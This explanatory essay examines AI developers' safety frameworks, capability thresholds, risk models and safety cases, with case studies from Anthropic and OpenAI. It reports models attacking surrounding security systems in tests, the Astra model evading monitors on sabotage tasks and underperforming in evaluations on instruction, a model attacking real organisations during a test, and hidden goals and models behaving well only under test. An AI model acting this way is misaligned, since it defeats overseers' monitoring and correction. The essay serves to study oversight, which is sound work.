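Making verification easier exposes some mistakes in specifications but not others. A specification that is too strict produces counterexamples, as with the 35 ACAS Xu networks, and engineers who examine them can discover that the requirement was at fault. One that is too loose, like the payment rule, produces a successful proof, so nobody has an obvious reason to look again. A reviewer has to search for such mistakes, for example by asking an AI for the worst behaviour the specification still allows. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly suggest using AI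 to criticise specifications and to find cases where two versions differ. This should help, but a person still has to decide which version matches what the company meant.

Making proof easier mostly shifts the difficulty to getting the specification right. Ammann also expects that, as proof becomes easier, trust will rest increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The shift is still worthwhile because a reviewer can examine a two-page specification more carefully than a 16,000-line program, but the benefit shrinks when the specification is nearly as long as the program. Success at proving mathematical theorems may therefore be a poor guide to software, since the statement of a famous conjecture is usually short and experts have studied it for years.

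Ammann points out that even after a proof is finished, a regulator needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system actually in use. If a developer proves one version of a program and installs another, the proof does not cover the installed version.

### What can be specified now

A requirement is easiest to specify when it concerns things a computer can observe, such as memory, payments or sensor readings. The table compares some requirements of that kind with two that nobody can yet specify adequately.

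| Requirement | Can people specify it now? | What a proof would leave out, or what prevents one |
|---|---|---|
| A program never reads memory outside its own area | Yes | Hardware faults |
| An agent spends at most £100 in total without approval | Yes | Whether the approver understood the request |
| Nobody can log in without the right credentials | Yes | Stolen credentials |
| A controller never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and directly ahead | Yes | Faulty sensors, and what the aircraft does next |
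| A DNA synthesiser refuses every sequence on a list | Yes | Dangerous sequences that are not on the list |
| A chatbot never gives harmful medical advice | No | Harm depends on the patient and on what the patient does |
| A model does not deceive | No | It depends on what the model believes and intends |

The DNA example shows how a small change in wording can make a requirement impossible to meet. An ordinary program can compare a sequence with a list, but proving that a new sequence could never contribute to a disease would require the knowledge of biology that Hatfield-Dodds says nobody has.

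Each obvious way to define "does not deceive" exactly has problems. A rule that every statement must be true would forbid fiction and honest mistakes, yet allow misleading statements that are true. A rule against stating what the model believes to be false would also allow those statements, and it requires evaluators to identify the model's beliefs from billions of numbers. A rule against causing false beliefs on purpose is closer to the ordinary meaning, but it requires a formal account of the model's intentions and the listener's mind.

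Developers can still specify what a deceptive model would be able to do. For example, they could prove that an agent's software never sends a message outside the company without a manager's approval. The proof would hold even if the model were deceptive, but the model could mislead the manager into approving a message.

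## Capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

The companies that develop the most advanced models use if-then commitments. If a model has a specified capability, called a capability threshold, the company will not release it, or in some cases will not train it further, without specified safeguards. For example, a company might promise that if a model can guide someone with basic scientific training through making a known biological weapon, it will not release the model until filters block such help and thieves cannot easily copy the model. These commitments are looser than a formal specification, which nobody can yet write for a requirement such as "does not help anyone build a biological weapon".

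Companies publish these commitments in documents called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic released its first in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar ones, and some governments now require them. A model that crosses a capability threshold can still be released if its safeguards are good enough, so the threshold does not limit harm directly the way a risk threshold does.

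### The argument for deciding in advance

A company that starts thinking about safeguards only when it has a dangerous model will be deciding at a bad moment. It has already paid for the training, a rival may be weeks from releasing something similar, and the safeguards may take months to build. Fixing X and Y beforehand helps with all of this, but only if four things are true:

1. People can name the dangerous abilities before any model has them.
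2. Tests can show when a model has reached them.
3. The company can specify safeguards that would be enough.
4. The company will keep to the rule when it becomes expensive.

Companies have done fairly well at naming the dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Sixteen months after publishing this version, OpenAI had a model that seemed to reach the framework's highest level of cyber ability, and the definition of that level described the model's abilities quite well.

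OpenAI tracks an ability only if it could plausibly cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new, immediate or impossible to remedy, and the ability must be measurable. A danger that nobody can measure therefore stays off the main list, however serious it is. OpenAI keeps a second list for research, which includes deliberate underperformance in tests.

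Developers also change their lists. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its list, saying that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and needed solutions from society as a whole. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now address persuasion through regulation or its ordinary usage rules.

Defining a capability threshold precisely is harder than naming the capability. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerned AI that could compress two years of past AI progress into one. According to Anthropic's (2026) version history, readers could take this to mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. Doubling productivity is probably much easier, since progress also depends on computing power. Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress.

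### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and a model that crossed a capability threshold needed the safeguards of the next level. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them.

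| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Ties safeguards to levels of ability |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Allows six months between rounds of tests, up from three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold in two and adds one for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes more kinds of insider from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop |
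| 3.0 | February 2026 | Separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold and states that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |

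Version 3.4 followed on 8 July 2026 and was still the newest that Anthropic (2026) listed in early December.

Anthropic began using ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, including classifiers that block dangerous biological and chemical content. It credits its early safety policy with making it develop these safeguards, and it found the cost reasonable.

In a review published in October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not followed every rule in its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. The missing techniques matter more than the delay, because weak elicitation can make a model look safer than it is. In one area, Anthropic also did not design its tests to provide the safety margin the policy called for, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale.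 It said its methods could not predict that far ahead with confidence. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk.

Version 2.2 is harder to judge because Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, and did so in the same month that it first applied the standard. Anthropic described the revision as minor, and it may have been, but outsiders cannot easily tell a correction from a weakened requirement when the change comes just before the standard is applied.

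### Why version 3.0 loosened the link

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for rewriting the policy. One was that it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Models had clearly come close to some thresholds, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed them.

Anthropic's main example is biology. Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But it cannot argue convincingly that the risk is high either, because passing a quick test of knowledge does not show that a model could guide a novice through months of laboratory work. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial finished.

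In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and needed more subjective judgement than the company would like.

Uncertainty about whether a model had crossed a capability threshold caused fewer problems inside Anthropic than outside it. When the company was unsure, it applied the stricter safeguards, which is a workable rule for one company. But it had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, and a developer that is unsure whether its model is dangerous has a weak argument for asking others to accept the burdens of acting.

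Anthropic's second reason was that it might not be able to build the strongest safeguards alone. RAND has described a security standard called SL5, intended to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers, and considers it "currently not possible". Anthropic expects that some safeguards for its higher levels would likewise need help from governments or other companies. Its third reason was that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

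Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy still matches safeguards to capabilities, but the full set of safeguards is now a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic's own commitments cover the measures it plans to take regardless of what other developers do. It publishes risk reports every three to six months and a roadmap of dated goals. It publicly grades its progress toward those goals but does not treat them as binding.

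One of those goals was for Anthropic to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that at least matched all the participants in its bug bounty combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Public goals can evidently drive useful work, but missing one would not stop a release, which the original rule was meant to do.

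### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Under the earlier versions of its safety framework, Anthropic treated important safeguards as requirements for launching and training new models. People relied on promises like this. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many employees joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. A commitment to make sacrifices is also worth little if the company drops it before it has to make the largest ones. Anthropic loosened the rule before its models reached the higher levels, two weeks after writing that it was getting harder to rule out one of the thresholds.

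The argument for changing the policy is that keeping an unworkable promise would have been worse. A company that commits to a standard it cannot meet alone has to stop, break its promise at a critical moment, or redefine the standard to make it easier to meet. Anthropic says it could have made compliance easy when writing the levels it had not yet defined, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. If Anthropic stopped, companies with weaker safeguards would continue. Changing the policy openly at least showed which protections were missing.

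This reply is more convincing about the safeguards than about the promise to wait. A company can't use security that doesn't exist, but it can always decline to release a model. Waiting would have had drawbacks for the company, but the rule was meant to make it wait anyway.

This late change is easier to defend because Anthropic disclosed its reasons, and two of them, the weakness of the tests and the limits of security, would hold however any model scored. The political reason is more troubling because it would justify loosening almost any commitment that rivals do not share, though it is relevant to how much good one company could do by holding back alone.

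### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's framework has two levels for each danger. A model at the High level could make an existing kind of severe harm significantly more likely, and one at the Critical level could create an unprecedented kind. The table summarizes the cyber thresholds.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI has to do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Secure the model, and add strong safeguards against misuse before release and against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use |
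| Critical | Without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits; or, given only a broad goal, devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

The wording leaves room for argument about how many systems count as "many" and how strong a defence has to be. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also calls it very unclear how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards against misuse work. The uncertainty about safeguards is the larger gap, because a company can apply a precise threshold faithfully and then accept weak evidence that its safeguards work.

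The framework also lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a model at one of these levels without comparable ones. OpenAI must first conclude that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions limit a race to the bottom but do not prevent one, since being slightly safer than a careless competitor is a low standard.

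OpenAI had defined the ability that marks the Critical level but not the safeguards for it. It wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

### The Astra decision

OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cyber ability in February 2026. Six months later, it could not rule out that its next major model, Astra, was Critical.

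| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Pauses some frontier training for two weeks after its agents break into Hugging Face |
| 7 August | Announces that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability in Astra and pauses Astra work that does not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Says that its largest planned training run is on hold and that it will revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarts the large run |
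| 1 September | Concludes that Astra is Critical and that its safeguards are sufficient |
| 3 September | Begins releasing it as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes safeguards the company adopted while it was still unsure whether Astra was dangerous. OpenAI began to monitor all use of Astra with software tools, and isolated its training and testing more strictly. A threshold should work this way when the tests are imperfect, because if a developer waits to establish that a model is dangerous before imposing safeguards, every weakness in its tests delays those safeguards.

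OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. If the monitoring system flags a likely serious breach and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

The threshold does not deserve all the credit for the two-week training pause, because the pause followed the Hugging Face break-in. It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed its framework exactly. Under the framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified a Critical standard. It paused the work that failed its new security requirements, but some Astra training and testing continued. OpenAI could argue that those requirements were the missing standard, and that in August it only suspected that Astra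 was Critical. But it wrote the requirements when the model already existed, and deciding in advance is meant to avoid that.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed its own guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might require a pause. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping development.

### The grounds for releasing it

On 1 September OpenAI announced that, in further tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it. Astra had also combined several flaws in an operating system to go from an ordinary account to full control. Cyber ability is easier to establish than biological ability because a working exploit proves it, and testers can safely run one on their own machines.

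OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra because it judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It considered harm both from people misusing Astra and from Astra itself taking unauthorised actions. Against misuse, it trained the model to refuse more attacks and limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first, and later to a wider group of defenders. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that businesses would get the model first so they could fix vulnerabilities.

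To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement, though even 100 tests without an attempt would still allow a failure rate of up to 3%. OpenAI added in a 9 September correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

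OpenAI's other protection was to monitor what Astra does and the reasoning it writes down. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitors did not notice when Astra underperformed in evaluations on testers' instructions, and Astra sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks. OpenAI points out that Astra did this mostly under instruction and was less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules. But monitoring is there for cases where that good behaviour fails, and these results give less reason to rely on it in those cases.

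OpenAI's first warning came 27 days before the release. The threshold led to delays, spending and restrictions. It is hard to say whether those were enough, because the framework has no measure of "sufficiently" and OpenAI made the judgement itself. Under the framework, an internal safety group advises, the company's leaders decide and a committee of the board oversees them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies.

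OpenAI does not appear to have published the promised revision of its April 2025 framework by early December 2026, so that version, which leaves the Critical standard undefined, seems to be the latest. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI gave early guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs and said it was still working on a framework to codify them. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's safeguards at each stage from research to release.

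### The pauses and proposed limits of November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic announced pauses of its own. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models until its filters against misuse improve, so that safety and security could keep up. Amodei also delayed the initial training of the next model by at least six weeks, to January, and said no incident had prompted this. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

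The company's leaders made these decisions; they were not triggered automatically by a model crossing a threshold. They support Anthropic's claim that it can hold back without a fixed rule. But the company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and outsiders have no agreed test of whether the filters have improved enough. The benefit may also be small. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days.

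Amodei thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable, and wants laws that limit the pace for every company. In October, Anthropic was already planning to publish a policy framework on the speed of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

OpenAI made a proposal on the same day as Anthropic's announcement. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises it as a series of agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate, starting with how well people can monitor the model. This is an if-then commitment for the whole industry, and it addresses the fear that a company that holds back alone will fall behind its competitors. The first limit and the way to pass it have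 not been decided.

To measure progress towards the limits, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the N words of a passage the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / N)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If that probability rises to one in five, the perplexity falls to 5. Any company can calculate perplexity without a long laboratory trial, and OpenAI predicted a closely related number, the loss, before it trained GPT-4.

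Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects limiting perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success.

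The last objection is especially serious, because perplexity avoids ambiguous measurement mainly by measuring how well a model predicts text rather than how dangerous it is. Suppose two companies start with identical models and one then trains its copy for months on breaking into computers. That copy could become far more dangerous without getting better at predicting ordinary text. A limit on perplexity would treat the two models alike unless other tests caught the difference.

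### How outsiders score the frameworks

The most detailed independent comparison comes from the nonprofit SaferAI. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They weighted the criteria by importance and the four areas in the table equally. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it.

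| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Google DeepMind | Cohere (lowest) | Median of all twelve | Best score on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 17% | 22% | 7% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 21% | 28% | 18% | 21% | 5% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% | 24% | 27% | 12% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 38% | 12% | 7% | 20% | 75% |
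| Overall | 34% | 33% | 24% | 20% | 8% | 18% | 54% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best commitment any company has made on each point. That score is three times the median, which undermines the excuse that better commitments are impractical.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and none scored above 10% on looking for kinds of danger nobody has thought of yet. The second result weakens the premise that companies can name dangerous abilities in advance. They have named several well but have no systematic way to find the ones they missed.

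The scores measure what companies wrote, not what the companies did or whether their thresholds were sensible. A difference of one percentage point means nothing when the scorers had to choose between ratings such as 25% and 50%. SaferAI also helped write the third-placed framework, from the Emirati company G42. Other rankings differ because they assess different things. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which also considers companies' wider safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

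The assessment covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, not the 2026 rewrite, version 3.0. The rewrite would probably lose marks for replacing requirements with goals and gain some for more outside review.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks suit a company's internal safety work better than public accountability, because vague commitments make the company's decisions hard to predict. In Astra's case, for example, someone who read OpenAI's framework in July 2026 could have predicted that a Critical model would be delayed, but not that OpenAI would release it within four weeks.

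## From test results to a judgement of risk

If a model solves 60% of a set of hacking problems, nobody can tell from the score how many criminals will use the model, how often they will succeed or how much damage they will do. OpenAI needed some view on these questions before it could call GPT-6 Astra's safeguards sufficient. Developers have two tools for explaining how they get from a score to such a conclusion. A risk model estimates how much harm a particular scenario would cause. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

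### Building a risk model

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk as a product:

risk = how often someone starts the sequence of events × the probability that the whole sequence succeeds × the harm if it does

Assessors choose a scenario, break it into steps, estimate each step without AI, estimate how AI would change it, and combine the results. If an attacker must complete k steps, the probability of completing them all is

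p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where each p is the probability of one step, given that the earlier ones succeeded. If the attacker instead has several independent routes to the same goal, the formula for aggregate risk given earlier yields the chance that at least one works.

In an invented example, criminals email small companies, pretend to be a supplier and ask for payment into a new bank account. The last column gives ranges that the assessor is 90% sure contain the true value.

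| Factor | Without AI | With AI, best estimate | With AI, 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | 100 to 144 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 200 to 800 |
| Chance that an employee believes the email | 10% | 15% | 10% to 22.5% |
| Chance that the company then pays | 20% | 20% | Fixed |
| Chance that the bank cannot recover the money | 50% | 50% | Fixed |
| Loss per success | £20,000 | £20,000 | Fixed |
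| Yearly loss | £4 million | £14.4 million | £6.3 million to £33 million |

A computer can produce the range in the bottom row by Monte Carlo simulation, which means picking a random value for each factor from its range, multiplying the values, and repeating this thousands of times. The range assumes that an error in one factor is unrelated to errors in the others. That is doubtful, because an assessor who overrates AI on one factor will probably overrate it on the others. If all the errors went in the same direction, the range would widen to between £4 million (no increase) and £52 million. Murray and colleagues allow for this by drawing all the values in each round of the simulation from the same expert.

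The loss without AI is also uncertain, because many victims never report fraud. If the £4 million estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of three, the range for the loss with AI becomes £3.6 million to £57 million, even if the errors are independent. At the low end, the loss without AI would probably be below £4 million too, so the range does not imply that AI might reduce fraud.

Testing the model would help with only one row of the table. Researchers could compare how many people believe emails written by the model and by criminals, but no test of a model shows how many people will take up fraud. The risk can also change while the model's test score stays the same. If companies started phoning their suppliers before changing bank details, and this cut the chance of payment from 20% to 2%, the yearly loss with AI would fall to £1.4 million, below the original £4 million.

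### Nine models of cyber risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack. These range from email scams by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and include ransomware and the sabotage of infrastructure. The paper takes the steps in each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and measures harm in dollars per year.

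The estimates for the case without AI came from government agencies, police, security companies, consultancies and the press, and one expert reviewed each model. The data were poor because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often keep quiet, so there is little information on how often any single step succeeds.

The estimates of AI's effect came from opinion, because no data connect a benchmark score to real attacks. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. They made estimates for up to ten factors at five levels of AI ability, discussed their reasoning and then estimated again. Each level corresponded to a task from one of two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, so the experts had to answer questions such as how many more ransomware groups there would be if AI could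 solve a particular puzzle. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

The human experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, and they disagreed more as the AI tasks became harder. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the estimate without AI, apparently having overlooked that estimate. An expert whose answer is far from everyone else's ought to be less sure of it and give a wider range. Some experts did this consistently, but for others the width of the range had almost no relationship to the answer's distance from the rest (the correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8).

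Claude's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because a model of this kind multiplies its three quantities (attackers, attempts and damage) together. If each were 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. In the ransomware scenario, the humans' estimate of the increase in risk was in places more than ten times Claude's, and nobody knows which was closer to the truth.

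In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of 2025 raised the estimated risk. In the other two, ransomware against large companies and state espionage, it appeared to lower it. Murray and colleagues give two reasons for this. The first is Claude's reasoning that AI tools would sometimes hinder skilled attackers. The second is that Claude's ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the original estimates, which removed the very high values that had raised the average. The second reason is a side effect of the method, so the result is poor evidence that AI makes espionage less dangerous.

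The models also assume that attackers can use all of the AI's capabilities without being blocked by safeguards, and that defenders do not improve. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

### Building a safety case

A risk model follows events in the order they would happen. Its estimate can serve as evidence in a safety case, which follows the steps of an argument. Six British industries already use safety cases, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts them to advanced AI. In this version, the developer describes the system and its setting, and replaces the vague promise of "no catastrophe" with specific outcomes to rule out. The developer then defends its assumptions about the setting, and argues that neither the parts of the system nor their interactions are likely to cause those outcomes. The argument holds for a fixed period,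 after which the developer has to make it again.

A much simplified, invented safety case about attacks on a power grid might look like this:

- **Top claim:** For the next six months, this model does not materially help a novice attack a power grid.
- **Claim 1:** The developer has identified the main ways a novice might use the model. *Evidence:* a review by grid engineers and security specialists.
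- **Claim 2:** The model does not help novices with the tasks those attacks require. *Evidence:* a trial on a simulated grid, in which novices with the model did no better than novices with only the internet.
  - **Claim 2a:** Anyone able to attack a real grid could also do the tasks in the trial. *Evidence:* a comparison with past attacks.
  - **Claim 2b:** Novices in the trial got as much help from the model as a novice could get in real life. *Evidence:* a record of their training, tools and time.
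- **Claim 3:** The model will not become much more helpful within six months. *Evidence:* the developer's plans for new tools and further training.
- **Assumptions:** The novice has no expert accomplice, and grid operators keep their present defences.

Suppose the novices had one hour with a plain chat window. The elicitation was then weak, so claim 2b fails. The trial result is still accurate, but it shows only that an hour of chat did not help. Without 2b, claim 2 and the top claim lose their support, although both may still be true. Claim 3 is also weaker, because within six months users may find the tools that the testers never tried. Claims 1 and 2a are unaffected.

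A case like this needs every branch to hold. If the developer is 95% sure of each of claims 1, 2a, 2b and 3, the probability that all four are true could be as low as 80%. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. For the four claims alone to provide that much assurance, the developer's doubt about each could average no more than 0.025%, and hardly any test of an AI system justifies such confidence. The risk of catastrophe is lower than these figures suggest, because a false claim does not always lead to one. A second argument can also help if it does not depend on the same tests.

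### Four kinds of argument

The power-grid case is an inability argument, like those discussed earlier for capability evaluations. Clymer and colleagues want the model to fail the test tasks even after evaluators have trained it on examples of how to do them.

A control argument accepts that the model may be capable of harm but holds that the restrictions around it would prevent the harm.

In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model could do the harm but reliably behaves well. The claim can fail if conditions in use differ from those in the tests, or if a rare input that no tester tried triggers disastrous behaviour. The developer can defend it by arguing that the model would cause a catastrophe only if it were deliberately waiting for a chance to misbehave, and then showing that it is not. Alternatively, the developer can examine the model's internals to determine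 whether it represents its own actions as harmful. Clymer and colleagues think both approaches probably need fundamental research advances.

In a deference argument, an AI adviser judges that another system is safe, and people accept its judgement because it is at least as reliable as a human expert's. The developer first has to show that the adviser is trustworthy, but the adviser too might behave well only in tests.

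Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these arguments roughly in this order as AI becomes more powerful. In cybersecurity, the first argument no longer works for the leading models. After GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's hardest test network, nobody could plausibly argue that it was incapable of serious attacks, and OpenAI relied on refusals, limited access and monitoring. The later arguments are less mature. Clymer and colleagues rated examples of all four kinds on how practical they are, how much confidence they could give and whether they would work for very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three.

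They also recommend that evaluators weigh each safety case against a "risk case", in which a second team argues that the AI system is dangerous. This is a good idea, because the people who build a safety case have little reason to keep looking for flaws once it seems complete. In the power grid example, the second team might spend two weeks building tools for the model and then repeat the trial. If novices now did much better, claim 2b would be false.

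The comparison with a trial is misleading in one respect. A criminal court acquits the defendant if the prosecution fails to prove its case, but a second team could fail to show that the system is unsafe simply because it had too little time or access. Evaluators should therefore keep the burden of proof on the developer and not accept a weak safety case just because the case against it was also weak.

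### How Anthropic arrived at "very low"

Anthropic's safety policy commits it to publishing regular risk reports, which are arguments of this kind about its models as a whole. In the first, from February 2026, Anthropic concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. It rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research "very low". It rated the risks from sabotage by its models and from help with known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from new kinds of weapon "low", with substantial uncertainty.

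The fear about automated research is that AI that can do nearly all of it could speed up technology enough to upset the balance of power or leave people unable to control the results. The table shows how Anthropic got from its evidence to the rating.

| Step | Measurement or judgement? |
|---|---|
| The model solves about 21 of 45 hard software problems, and nearly reaches the top score on most tasks in an internal set of research tests | Measurement |
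| It scores 0.613 on a second internal set, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher | Measurement, against a level that the test's designer chose by judgement |
| None of 16 staff think it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months | A count of people's judgements |
| It is far from able to automate all of Anthropic's AI research | Judgement |
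| The risk of a catastrophe is therefore very low | Judgement |

The tests alone did not support the rating, since the model had passed the level meant to rule out an entry-level researcher's ability. Anthropic relied mainly on the staff survey, which asked whether the model could become a replacement "with over 50% probability". If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, the result would still have been none out of 16. Their estimates of how much the model raised productivity also varied widely, from 30% to 700%.

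Automating all of Anthropic's research is much harder than replacing one junior researcher, so a model that cannot replace a junior researcher is very unlikely to be able to automate all the research. The rating may well have been right, but it is hard to check because Anthropic had no agreed figure for how likely a catastrophe of this kind would be.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, written after METR had seen additional non-public material, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The reviewers had significant concerns about the rigour of the argument. They did not publish the review until May, about three months after customers began using the model (METR, 2026), so it could not have affected the release decision.

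The sabotage rating had better support. Anthropic argued that its training seldom produces models with dangerous goals, that its tests had found no such goals in Opus 4.6, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them. To show that its methods work, it cited an exercise in which an automated audit caught 7 of 10 odd behaviours that researchers had planted in an older model. With that 70% detection rate, the earlier formula for an unsuccessful search implies that a clean audit lowers a 5% chance of a dangerous goal to 1.6%, and a 20% chance to 7%. The exercise measured the detection rate, but the starting probability is a judgement. The detection rate may also be lower for goals that arise naturally in a newer model, though Anthropic also used human investigators and several other methods.

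METR reviewed the same argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would help in some places. Anthropic sent METR a revised version of the report in March, and METR expected the public version to change to match it.

### What changed by August

In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic said it had become less certain after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Part of its argument in February was that if earlier models had had dangerous goals, warning signs would probably have appeared in use. Incidents such as Mythos 5's attacks on real organisations during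 a test weaken that kind of argument for later models, even if the cause was confusion rather than a hidden goal.

The August report also revealed that Anthropic had been wrong to assume its bioweapon filters were always running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they had been off for exchanges with contractors for eleven months, a period that included the February report. Anthropic had counted those filters among its main protections against biological misuse. Contractors are easier to identify than members of the public, so the added danger was probably much smaller than 133 million exchanges suggests. Red-teaming the filters would not have revealed the problem, because they worked wherever they were switched on. Clymer and colleagues propose a separate step for defending assumptions about the setting, which is meant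 to catch mistakes like this.

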